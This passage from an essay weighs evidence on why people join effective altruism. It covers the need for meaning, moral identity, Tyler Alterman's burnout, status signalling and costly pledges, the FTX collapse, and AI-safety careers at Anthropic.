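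Non-religious people seem more likely to join, which fits the claim that people join out of a need for meaning. But there are other possible explanations. Religious people may already give through their churches, and some dislike EA's impartiality. Friends also recruit friends. One reader of the survey pointed out that people like to be around others who resemble them, so a group that starts out mostly atheist will tend to stay that way. Many atheists are also content, so having no religion does not mean that someone lacks meaning.

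Testing the claim that people join out of a need for meaning requires separating these non-religious members into those who lost a faith and those who never had one, since only the former can have a religion-shaped hole in Torres's sense. Sleegers and Moss report nothing about upbringing. LessWrong's reader surveys in the early 2010s did ask about the religion of respondents' families, but the answers would need to be compared with those of similar people who never took to the forum. The sister blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex, also surveys its readers, but many of them belong to neither movement, so the results would describe the blog's readers more than the movements' members.

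A direct test would measure meaning before people join. Researchers could give new students the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which has five statements about having meaning and five about searching for it, and see who joined an EA group over the next few years. At the invented university above, they would have to question 10,000 students to end up with 50 members. It would be easier to hand out the questionnaire at the year's first meeting of an EA group, a rowing club, a debating society and a Christian union. If newcomers to the EA group scored no higher on searching for meaning than new rowers, that would count against the claim that people join EA because they need meaning.

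## The wish to be a good person as a reason for joining

Besides the need for meaning, critics say that people join effective altruism because they want to think of themselves as good. Almost everyone wants this, so the claim is easy to believe but doesn't explain why so few people join. The most detailed evidence comes from one very committed former member, who says the need to be good took over only after he had joined.

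### Moral identity

Moral identity is how central being a good person is to someone's picture of themselves. Aquino and Reed devised a questionnaire to measure it in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002). People read a list of nine traits, such as caring, fair and honest, imagine someone who has them, and then rate ten statements. Five statements measure internalisation, or how much having the traits matters to the person, and five measure symbolisation, or how much the person shows the traits to others, for instance through clothes, hobbies or membership of organisations. Researchers still use both parts, and *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026) compares them across 67 countries.

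Acting on moral identity differs from seeking meaning or status. A woman who returns a lost wallet because she would be ashamed to keep it is acting on her moral identity, even though returning wallets gives her life no purpose. A man who gives anonymously, and would think less of himself if he stopped, gains no standing from his gifts. Symbolisation is closer to status-seeking than internalisation is.

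Aquino and Reed tested whether the two parts predict good behaviour. They asked 330 business graduates whether they had volunteered in the past two years. Those who scored higher on either part were more likely to say yes. They also gave the questionnaire to 145 high-school students, whose teacher ran a food drive three months later and secretly recorded who brought cans. Only internalisation predicted who gave. Each extra point on its five-point scale raised the odds of giving by 80%, which would take a student with a 50% chance of giving to about 64%. Symbolisation therefore predicted the volunteering that graduates reported but not the giving that students didn't know was being recorded, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

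The link between moral identity and moral behaviour is modest. *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22. With a correlation of that size, about 57% of people in the top half for moral identity would also be in the top half for moral behaviour, compared with 50% if there were no link. Studies that relied entirely on self-reports found a stronger link. Moral identity predicted behaviour no better than other psychological traits did. People with a stronger moral identity do seem to have stronger feelings about morality. *Linking moral identity with moral emotions* (Lefebvre and Krettenauer, 2019) reports correlations of about 0.3 between moral identity and positive emotions such as pride, so doing good may be more rewarding for people who care about being good.

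The graduates' average score for internalisation was 4.6 out of 5. If ordinary business graduates care that much about being good, the wish to be good can't by itself explain why only a few tens of thousands of people have joined EA. A critic would have to show that effective altruists care more about being good than other donors, or that EA offers them a way of being good that they couldn't find elsewhere.

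### What the name implies

In *Defective Altruism*, published in Current Affairs, the magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, argues that the second of these is true and cites the movement's name as evidence. He writes that people who call themselves effective altruists adopt "being better than other people" as an identity, because the name implies that everyone else is ineffective, selfish or both. He also points out that the founders used "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders" as a placeholder name, though apparently as a joke.

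Robinson also remembers a graduate student who told a law student not to become a public defender. He said somebody else would fill that post, whereas she could save lives by joining a corporate firm and giving most of her salary to a malaria charity. She became angry, and he took this as a sign that she couldn't handle the logic.

The name "effective altruism" is weak evidence about members' motives. A handful of people chose it in 2011, and most members joined later. Other movements have flattering names too, and some members call themselves "aspiring" effective altruists because they find the name presumptuous without the qualifier. The story about the law student is better evidence because it describes how someone behaved, but it is only one conversation. Robinson's main objection to EA, that it neglects political movements, does not depend on whether its members are humble.

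### Saints and do-gooders

In "Moral Saints" (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf asked whether it would be desirable to be as morally good as possible. She defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as it can be, and described two kinds. A Loving Saint is happy when other people are happy, so helping them is no sacrifice. A Rational Saint wants the same things as anyone else but gives them up out of duty. Either way, someone who spends every free hour feeding the hungry has no time to read novels or play the oboe, and Wolf thought such a life would look "strangely barren". She concluded that there must be more to a good life than morality. Her argument is about how to live and doesn't explain why anyone would try to be a saint.

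Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning* (2015) profiles people who go to unusual lengths to help others, including a couple who adopted 20 children, people who gave a kidney to a stranger, and Julia Wise, an early effective altruist. MacFarquhar traces a long history of suspicion towards such people, including from psychoanalysts who thought that extreme selflessness concealed something unhealthy. She notices that the suspicion mostly disappears in wartime, when people expect one another to leave their families and risk their lives for strangers. Do-gooders, in her account, live as if it were always wartime. If she is right, they may differ from other people less in their need to be good than in their belief that there is already an emergency.

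### One child after another

The belief that there is always an emergency comes largely from the drowning-child argument in Peter Singer's 1972 essay. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer explains this by saying that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A donation to the right charity also saves a child at a modest cost, and Singer thinks distance makes no moral difference, so he concludes that we ought to donate.

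Singer's argument for saving a child still applies after a donor has saved one. Going by the figures he gave in reply to the Pentagon, saving a life costs about $4,000, so someone with $60,000 a year who gives 10% saves one or two children. They still have $54,000, and the next $4,000 matters less to them than a life does to a child, so the argument applies again. It stops applying only when giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a life. Singer accepted this in 1972, but in later books he asked most people for far less, around 5% of income from those who are comfortably off.

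Some philosophers reject the conclusion. Liam Murphy argues that nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone did their share. Singer answers that if ten adults see ten children drowning and five of the adults walk away, the other five shouldn't save one child each and leave the rest in the water.

The argument for giving can persuade people who have no special need to be good. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, describe an experiment in which thousands of people could give away up to $10 or keep it. Those who had read nothing gave $2.58 on average. Those who had read one of five short arguments for giving averaged between $3.32 and $3.98, and Singer co-wrote the most successful one. The experiment shows that an argument can change what people do, though giving about a dollar more is a much smaller step than changing careers.

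People who badly want to be good, and who think that falling short makes them bad, will still be bad by their own standard however much they give. The argument for giving is easier to live with if they simply want children to live, because then they can be glad about each child they save.

### From wanting to help to despair

Tyler Alterman, who compared his time at the Centre for Effective Altruism to a vitamin deficiency, has described his own experience of this trap. Before he found EA, he was happy in New York, where he wrote songs for his friends and danced until morning, but it bothered him that billions of people had nothing like his life. In 2013 he searched online for how to make a difference and came across Singer.

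Alterman then read an article that proposed using dead children as a unit of currency, with each worth $800, the estimated cost of saving one child. He had little money, but he thought he could raise $800 in about two hours. Since a film takes that long to watch, he concluded that watching one made him a murderer.

He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends. He gave up art, old friends, phone calls to his mother and the hope of becoming a father. He judged other effective altruists for playing video games and cooking elaborate dinners. He also asked the article's writer for a sequel about time, but the writer declined and warned him that nobody can be effective all the time without going crazy.

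After a couple of years Alterman was running out of energy. When he learned that even Elon Musk, his role model, made time for fun, he allowed himself films, poems and dancing again, but only to regain the energy to work. While dancing he wondered how to dance usefully. His old pleasures stopped refreshing him, and eventually he lost the will to live. He didn't tell his friends, who were all colleagues by then, because he thought that disrupting their work would also make him a murderer. He spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses, afraid that if he recovered he would have to turn himself back into a machine for doing good.

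Alterman got better after asking where his obligation came from. He had thought of an obligation as something he would be bad for not doing, but he could find nobody, divine or human, who was imposing it. He then changed Singer's example of the drowning child, asking whether you would still want to save the child if the universe had declared you good forever, whatever you did. Alterman said he would, as did 96% of the 697 people who answered a similar question he posted on Twitter. He concluded that he had been using guilt to force himself to do something he already wanted to do.

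Alterman's question separates the wish to help from the wish to be good better than most questionnaires do. But his poll is weak evidence, because his followers answered it and few people would admit to themselves, even anonymously, that they'd let a child drown. His own story supports only part of the critics' claim. The need to be good drove him for years and nearly destroyed him, but he says he first came to EA because he wanted to help.

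### More than one goal

Effective altruists have two replies to people in Alterman's position. Schubert and Caviola give the more common one, which is that people who work all the time burn out and do less good. This is sensible advice, but Alterman had already tried resting so that he could work, and it didn't help because rest had become one more duty.

Julia Wise, for years the Centre for Effective Altruism's community liaison, gives a different reply. As a young donor, Wise once cried over a candy apple because the money could have gone to someone who needed it more. For a time she also thought it would be wrong to have children, though she later had them. In "You have more than one goal, and that's fine" (2019), Wise writes that when she gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick relative, she does it to support the friend, not to improve the world as much as possible. She takes the money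 from the budget she uses for coffee with friends, and considers cost-effectiveness only when spending from her separate budget for improving the world.

Wise's reply doesn't refute Singer, since the coffee money could still save a child. But it lets people stop treating every dollar as a test of character, and most members seem to live more as Wise recommends than as Alterman did. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 effective altruists for *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. On average, the respondents said they gave 15.6% of their income to charity, which is about four times the 3.7% in a comparison group from the general public but still leaves most of their income for other uses.

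Giving What We Can asked its members why they had pledged, and 124 replied. Almost half ranked the responsibility that comes with being born in a rich country among their top three reasons. Statements about the charities' effectiveness also scored highly, closely followed by one about acting in line with one's values, which is close to moral identity. A statement about satisfaction or peace averaged only 3.3 out of 5. One German member wrote that giving "has become an important part of my identity", which suggests that this happened after he started. However, people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually keen, and wanting to feel like a good person is hard to admit.

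### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

How people use their money is harder to fake. If donors mainly want to feel good, they should care that they helped but not much about how many they helped. Economists call the pleasure of giving, regardless of what the gift achieves, a "warm glow".

In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average offers were about $80, $78 and $88, which works out to 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

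Donations to real disasters can look similar. Schubert and Caviola compare two catastrophes in 2010, which affected three million people in Haiti and 20 million in Pakistan. Donors gave $3.1 billion for Haiti and $2.1 billion for Pakistan, or about ten times as much per affected person for Haiti. There may have been other reasons for the difference.

EA tells people to give where their money does the most good, rather than where giving feels best. This is the best single argument against the idea that its members give in order to feel good, since anyone who wants that feeling can get it for less money by donating to a local animal shelter.

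One weakness of the argument is that people may ignore scale for reasons unrelated to their motives. Each group in the bird study saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with. Schubert and Caviola report that people respond more to scale when they see the options side by side, and effective altruists nearly always see them that way, because charity evaluators publish rankings. So even a donor who wanted only to feel good might respond to the numbers after reading GiveWell's website. But when researchers told members of the public that one charity was 100 times as effective as the average one, only 56% gave it everything.

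A critic can also answer, as Schulman might about therapy, that the calculating itself produces the glow. On this view, someone proud of being unsentimental will feel better about helping 200,000 birds than 2,000, because choosing the larger number confirms their self-image. Some of the evidence fits this. Law and colleagues found that effective altruists enjoy hard thinking more than the general public does and do better at puzzles with tempting wrong answers. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that effective altruists who felt moral concern for a wider range of people and animals chose effective charities more often in a donation task, while those who agreed more strongly with the principle of helping everyone impartially did not.

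But other evidence suggests that people can respond to scale without making it part of their identity. The 2026 study included 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. They scored lower than the general public on a questionnaire about the importance of effectiveness, so they hardly see themselves as calculating, but in the donation task they too chose the effective charity more often than the public did. The task cost participants nothing, though, and only one $1 donation per person was real. PsyPost reports that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge scored lower than others on a general tendency to look for the best possible option, which would be surprising if optimising were central to their identity.

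A better experiment would make people choose between doing more good and working out for themselves how to do it. Researchers could give each participant $100 for charity. Participants could choose the charity themselves or leave the choice to a panel whose picks have done 20% more good in the past, in which case they would never learn where the money went. Someone who only wants to help should let the panel choose, so refusing would suggest a need to work out the answer personally. The researchers would also have to ask how much participants trust the panel, since distrust alone could make someone refuse. Some effective altruists already do something similar by joining donor lotteries, in which people pool their money and one winner decides where all of it goes, so most entrants give up any say over their own donation.

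### Who finds effective altruism appealing

Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and two colleagues looked for traits that predict interest in EA. They wrote more than 100 statements about helping others, asked 534 Americans how much they agreed with them, and found that the answers reflected two traits. They called one expansive altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for others, including strangers, animals and future people. The other was effectiveness-focus, a willingness to choose whatever does the most good even when another option feels better. The two traits were only weakly correlated (0.23), so many people have one without the other. The researchers also tested students at New York University and people who already called themselves effective altruists.

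| Group | People | Expansive altruism (out of 7) | Effectiveness-focus (out of 7) | Scored 5 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 534 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14% |
| New York University students | 938 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 12% |
| Effective altruists | 226 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 81% |

After members of the public read a short introduction to EA, expansive altruism correlated at 0.47 with wanting to learn more and at 0.49 with being open to a career change. Effectiveness-focus correlated with these at 0.21 and 0.19, but more strongly with liking the introduction (0.49).

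The correlations were much weaker when money was involved. The students could take their $20 payment for completing the study as a gift card or donate it to GiveWell, and expansive altruism correlated with donating at 0.11. As with moral identity, what people say about their own goodness predicts their other statements better than it predicts their behaviour.

These results seem to favour the view that people join EA because they agree with it, but the researchers took their statements from EA's own ideas, so people who agreed with them would be expected to like EA. The statements also don't measure how much being good matters to someone's self-image. A person who says they would make large sacrifices for strangers may care about strangers, or may like to think of themselves as someone who does. Adding Aquino and Reed's ten statements to the same survey would show whether moral identity predicts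 interest in EA after accounting for people's values.

Whether someone joins probably also depends on chance. Only 7.4% of the students could show that they clearly understood what EA was, but 25% agreed with its main ideas after reading a brief introduction. Many people who would like EA may be outside it because nobody has told them about it.

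## Status as a motive

People need an audience to gain status and the invitations, deference and job offers that tend to come with it, but they can satisfy a wish to be good in private. This makes the status claim easier to test than the need claim, since researchers can change who is watching. The collapse of FTX in 2022 changed what the audience thought of effective altruism. A year later, nearly a third of the members who answered one survey had stopped saying "EA" while still promoting its ideas, but only a few per cent had stopped the work or the giving.

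### Charity as display

In a 2015 talk at effective altruists' San Francisco conference, the economist Robin Hanson challenged them to consider whether altruism is anything more than social signalling. That May, in the Rationally Speaking podcast episode *Most human behavior is signaling* (2015), he had argued more broadly that our motives for choices about school, shopping and medical care evolved mainly to shape what other people think of us. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler applied this theory to charity.

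They argue that donors who mainly wanted to help would find out what their money achieves, and few do. Such donors also wouldn't mind whether anyone knew about their gifts, yet people rarely give anonymously. According to Shortform's *Why Do People Donate to Charity*, the book also says that people are more likely to give when an attractive member of the sex they're interested in asks them, and that they favour well-known charities such as United Way partly because others will recognise the name and give them credit. The economists Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad had noticed something similar in 1996. When a university lists its donors by size of gift, in brackets such as $500 to $999, most of the gifts in a bracket are at the very bottom of it.

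Simler and Hanson add that givers hide this purpose from themselves. Someone who openly gave for show would impress nobody, so givers benefit from believing their own kinder explanation. *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of their book, summarizes the thesis as people deceiving themselves in order to deceive others.

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary donors, and effective altruists behave differently. They look up what their money achieves and give it to little-known charities. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), Hanson acknowledged that a donor who wants to impress people by giving to an effective charity has to convince them that it is effective, and may come across as "holier than thou" in the process.

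Schubert and Caviola argue that a thoroughly cynical theory can't explain how much people sacrifice for others, and a thoroughly idealistic one can't explain how little those sacrifices achieve. Hanson's theory that people give to show off explains both fairly well, since showing off costs real money and doesn't require results, but it has more trouble explaining why some donors check the results.

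### Testing a motive that people hide from themselves

If people don't know their own motives, asking them won't help much. A member who denies caring about status might be deceiving herself, and a member who admits it seems to confirm the theory. If both answers count as support, neither can test the theory. In the comments on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, a post about people who avoid the EA label, one member wrote that "some part of my brain is always unconsciously tracking status". That is probably true of nearly everyone, but it doesn't tell us how much of the member's behaviour status explains.

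"Motive" can also mean either the reason a behaviour evolved or what moves a person now. Parental love evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but a father sitting up with a sick child isn't thinking about genes, and people love adopted children too. Generosity may likewise have evolved because it won allies, even if a particular donor has no interest in allies. If Hanson's theory is only about evolution, it applies to every generous act and gives no reason to suspect effective altruists more than anyone else. Critics of EA usually make the stronger claim that the wish for status moves effective altruists now. If so, effective altruists should behave differently when their audience changes.

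Researchers could test whether status motivates donors by telling half of a group that their names will appear on a public list and promising the other half secrecy. They could also ask effective altruists to choose between a malaria charity and a local hospice, once in front of other effective altruists and once in front of hospice volunteers. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should choose the same charity both times, while someone who wants approval should switch. Finally, researchers could track who leaves a cause when it goes out of fashion.

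### What a costly pledge reveals

In economics, a costly signal is an act that shows a hidden quality because people who lack the quality would find the act too difficult or expensive. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of education. Even a degree that teaches nothing useful can show employers that a graduate is able, if less able people would find it too hard to get.

Suppose that a pledge to charity costs $10,000 a year. A sincere giver values the good it does at $6,000, so her net cost is $4,000. An insincere giver doesn't value the good at all, so his cost is the full $10,000. Whether each of them pledges depends on how much the status is worth to them:

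| Value of the status | Sincere giver's gain or loss | Insincere giver's gain or loss | Who pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | –$1,000 | –$7,000 | nobody |
| $5,000 | +$1,000 | –$5,000 | only the sincere |
| $12,000 | +$8,000 | +$2,000 | everyone |

If the status is worth between $4,000 and $10,000, only sincere people pledge, so a pledge proves sincerity. If it is worth more than $10,000, everyone pledges, so a pledge is not evidence of sincerity.

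In the $5,000 case, the sincere giver needs both motives to pledge. She values the good done at $6,000 and the status at $5,000, and neither alone would cover the $10,000 cost. She would never have pledged in secret, but a critic would be wrong to conclude from this that she doesn't care about others. Another giver, who values the good done at $11,000, would pledge even if nobody found out. As long as pledging brings status, both will pledge, and other people can't tell them apart.

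The $12,000 case can't last if people admire pledgers only for being sincere. Suppose that 20 people in 100 are sincere, and that admiration is worth $12,000 to a pledger whom everybody believes to be sincere, and proportionately less when people have doubts. If all 100 pledge, each has only a 20% chance of being sincere, so the admiration is worth $2,400. That is less than the $10,000 the pledge costs, so insincere people drop out until only four remain alongside the 20 sincere pledgers. At that point the admiration is worth 20/24 of $12,000, or $10,000, which equals the cost. A fashionable movement may therefore attract some insincere members without being full of them. But if membership also brings rewards that don't depend on sincerity, such as introductions to investors, many more insincere people could stay.

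All of this assumes that people keep their pledges. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that the organisation can see donations from only about 30% of its roughly 10,000 pledgers. It has what it calls weak evidence that many of the others aren't meeting the pledge, and its survey of pledgers who don't record their donations found no meaningful sign that most were giving. Some do give without reporting it, because the pledge doesn't require a record.

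Pledgers can put an orange diamond next to their names online, and nobody checks whether they have paid. The pledge alone is therefore a much weaker signal than a record of donations. Some people may leave their pledges unpaid because they wanted only the credit, and others because they lost a job or lost interest. To distinguish these explanations, Giving What We Can could compare pledgers who display the diamond with equally involved pledgers who don't. If those who display it are no less likely to pay, the diamond probably isn't attracting many people who want only the credit.

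### Whether doing the most good impresses people

Effective altruism seems to be a poor way to win the admiration of people in general. Burum, Nowak and Hoffman argued in 2020 that effectiveness earns little social reward because it is hard to observe. Everyone can agree on whether someone gave to charity, but it takes research to find out whether the charity was a good one, and people may disagree about the answer. In their experiments, donors were more sensitive to how much good their money would do when it would help themselves or their families. People deciding whether to reward a donor paid little attention to effectiveness or even to the size of the gift. The lack of social reward for effectiveness might also explain why people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

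Other researchers have found that judging actions by their consequences can harm a person's reputation. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) showed online participants how other people had answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train from hitting five others. Participants rated those who refused to push as more moral and trustworthy, and preferred them as partners in a game where a player hands over money and hopes the partner will return a fair share. The preference disappeared when the choice was whether to switch the train to another track, which most participants approved of. The experiment may not apply to EA, because a donor who chooses malaria nets over guide dogs doesn't physically harm one person to save others.

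Montealegre and colleagues (2020) tested how people judge donors who calculate, in six studies with 1,961 people. In one scenario, a fundraiser shows a man, John, a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faces starvation. In one version, Rokia's story moves John and he donates. In the other, he wonders whether his money could do more elsewhere, asks for the charity's statistics, and donates because they show it is the most cost-effective. Rokia's charity gets the money either way, but participants thought the calculating John had a worse moral character and would make a less desirable friend or partner. Most of this penalty disappeared if he showed empathy before he calculated. Participants thought worst of people who gave nothing.

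They also thought that the calculating donor was more reasonable and competent. Giving warmly to a famous charity is therefore probably a better way to be liked by neighbours, though choosing charities by calculation might do more to make software engineers think a donor clever. However, Kawamura and colleagues (2020) found that people rated helpers as both warmer and more competent when they achieved more at the same cost. All these studies measured what people think of a stranger they have just read about, so they are better evidence about a donor's reputation with the public than about how friends and colleagues would react.

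### Rank inside the movement

Few people care equally about everyone's opinion. Teenagers often dress in ways that annoy most adults because they want other teenagers to approve. An effective altruist could similarly give up some of the public's good opinion to earn the respect of other effective altruists, and the reputation experiments can't rule this out.

In an essay written when the movement was young, Jonah Sinick, a former research analyst at GiveWell, explained how effective altruists could come to rank themselves by how much good they do. Income is partly a measure of status, and people use it to compare themselves with others. Effective altruists try to measure how much good each person does, and Sinick argued that this measure can work in the same way. He expected that members would want to believe they were doing more good than other people, and would therefore tend to overrate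 the causes that suit their own skills, underrate everyone else's, and persuade newcomers to make the same mistake.

Sinick didn't think this was all bad, since the wish to rank highly could motivate people to do a lot of good. He also didn't think it was always the main motive. He suggested that members take pride in doubting flattering estimates of their own impact. His warning is plausible, but he offered no data to support it. He also gave no examples, because he thought naming them would set the movement's factions against each other.

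Researchers could test for this bias by comparing applicants who narrowly got jobs in AI safety with those who narrowly missed them, since the two groups should be much alike. If status distorts judgement as Sinick feared, those who got jobs should later rate AI safety as more important than those who didn't. But working in the field would also teach them about it, which could change their ratings, so it would be better to survey both groups within days of the decision, before anyone had started.

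Rank inside the movement explains why people stay and which causes they choose better than it explains why they join. A student at her first meeting has no rank to protect and hardly knows what the others admire. She might still join because the members impress her and she wants to impress them, but she could find that in plenty of other student societies, most of which don't ask members to donate a tenth of their income.

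### Pay, shares and influence in AI safety

For years, people who worried about AI taking over could expect modest pay and some ridicule, even from effective altruists. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher quoted in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major EA cause, though he now thinks he was wrong. Someone looking for prestige is unlikely to have chosen this subject in 2005, although the early researchers may have enjoyed the respect of a small circle.

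The incentives are now very different. Forlini writes that many effective altruists have gravitated to the top AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and later fell closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so at $1 trillion, each 1% of the company owned by staff is worth an average of about $2 million per employee. Early employees usually hold far more than later ones, and Nolan reports that most of those at Anthropic came from the AI safety community. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the listing has created billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective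 altruists, openly or secretly, or are at least curious about EA.

Money and influence differ from status. A person can enjoy money in secret, and influence appeals both to the vain and to anyone who thinks something important is going wrong. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a major EA funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. A person who believes that AI could be catastrophic has a good reason to want that job, even if it were unpaid and nobody knew who held it. A safety job at a leading company now resembles the $12,000 case in the pledge example, in which sincere and insincere people make the same choice. Taking such a job in 2026 therefore reveals less about a person's motives than working on the problem for little pay did in 2010.

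Pay and prestige can also influence what people believe. An employee with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to think the company should keep building. But the same job can be embarrassing among safety researchers elsewhere. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The biggest financial rewards in AI safety come from working with the companies, not from predicting doom. This counts against the idea that people exaggerate the danger to get ahead, though it fits the worry in Williams (2026), *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

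Jacob Coxon gave up some of this money when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the company was being reckless. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) repeats the widely reported account that Coxon left two months before his shares vested and that more than 100 million people read his post within a day. Leaving then was a costly signal, because someone who cared only about money would have waited. But it doesn't show whether he was sincere or wanted attention, since he got a great deal of it.

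Goertzel objects that Coxon had feared AI long before he worked at the companies, and that an EA network helped plan the publicity. But a long-held belief is a sign of sincerity, and Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Someone who wanted to warn the public would probably plan for publicity too.

Status within the movement may also bring money. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) alleges that EA's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If so, members have a practical reason to care what other members think of them. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years, even though AI safety now gets the most emphasis. Both claims could be true, because AI safety grants often pay members' salaries, while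 most of the money granted for malaria nets is spent on the nets themselves. Robinson's point suggests that EA money hasn't simply followed the most fashionable cause, although a few very large donors decide where much of it goes.

### Who left when the name lost its prestige

The FTX collapse came close to being a natural experiment in whether members stay when a movement loses its prestige. Many should have left if they mainly wanted outsiders to admire them, but if they mainly wanted to do the work, they should have carried on, perhaps under another name.

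In the pledge example, if the value of the status falls from $5,000 to $1,000, the giver who values the good done at $6,000 will stop, although she is as sincere as before. So leaving doesn't prove that someone was only after status. Staying is more informative, because those who stay must have enough other reasons or care about an audience that hasn't changed its mind.

The loss of prestige was also not widespread. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* discusses a survey in which most people had never come across EA. Of the 233 who had, only 18 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. The damage was probably greatest among people who follow technology, finance or philanthropy, and many EA members work with such people.

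Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, asked 398 members in December 2023 and early January 2024 what they had changed:

| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA | 6.3% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 5.5% |
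| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4.3% |
| Stopped donating to EA projects | 2.5% |

About twelve times as many people dropped the name as stopped donating. Those who dropped it clearly cared what others thought of them or their projects, but most didn't need the name's prestige to keep donating. Enthusiasm fell somewhat, with 39% of respondents less engaged than a year earlier and 29% more engaged. Among those who explained what they disliked about the community, only 13% cited FTX as a very important reason.

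The obvious weakness, as Moss and colleagues point out, is that people who quit a movement rarely answer its surveys. If people who had stopped working on EA projects were only a fifth as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share who had stopped would be about 18% instead of 4.3%. That would be a serious loss, though still smaller than the roughly 26% who would have carried on without the EA name.

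Other figures don't depend on people who left answering questions about leaving. About 1,600 people gave their gender in the movement's regular survey in 2020, about 3,200 in 2022 and about 1,900 in 2024. Some of those missing in 2024 may have been people who joined in 2022, when EA had plenty of money and flattering press, and their departure would fit the status claim best. But the number of responses also depends on how widely people share the survey.

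*CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) reports that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943, while the number of people logging in to its forum barely changed. The centre's strategy document, *Stewardship*, says that it deliberately gave growth a low priority in 2024 and then made it a main goal, so some of the decline and recovery may reflect how hard the centre was recruiting.

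About 1,100 people also took the 10% pledge in 2025, and Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the growth over the previous year at 24%. They joined when association with effective altruism carried less prestige than in early 2022, although many of them may never donate.

In 2022, 10.2% of respondents to the movement's survey said their main career strategy was earning to give, the path that Bankman-Fried had made famous. In 2024, after his conviction, 15% did. Fewer people answered in 2024, so the number earning to give probably didn't rise, and respondents were also older and more likely to have jobs. But if people had chosen this path for its glamour, the share would probably have fallen sharply.

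The Trump administration's campaign of September 2026 is a poorer test because most effective altruists lean left, and an attack from this administration could raise their standing among their friends. Singer cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people who are familiar with EA's principles support it. In mid-October, a month after the campaign began, Robinson pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference as a sign that it was "on an up right now", but many attendees had probably made their plans before the campaign. Olvera (2026) notes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that much of the movement has kept quiet under attack. People may be quiet because they are protecting their reputations or because they are busy with work such as delivering malaria nets.

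### The denials at Anthropic

Daniela and Dario Amodei, who run Anthropic, are the best-known people to distance themselves from EA. Daniela told *Wired* in March 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, which she thought was somewhat outdated. eNCA describes Dario as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance from it. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, is a leading proponent of EA and works at Anthropic.

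Members who discussed such denials under *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* suggested several explanations besides embarrassment about FTX:

- Anthropic's staff may disagree with much of what effective altruists say about AI, especially on whether anyone should be building it.
- People near political power have tactical reasons to avoid a controversial label.
- Someone who belongs to a movement looks less objective when discussing its causes.
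- Some members felt that EA's leaders had let them down.
- Many people who worked on EA causes, at least in Britain, already avoided the label before 2020.

Only some of these reasons concern status, and an outsider can't tell from a short answer in an interview which of them applies.

The denials are a problem for the argument in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026). A label can make a fortune look respectable only if the label is respectable and the rich person uses it. Both were true of Bankman-Fried before November 2022, but executives who say they are not effective altruists don't use the label. Their donations will be better evidence than what they call themselves. Anthropic's founders have committed to giving away most of their wealth, and they can begin selling shares to do so now that the company is publicly traded.

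## The charge that these communities are cults

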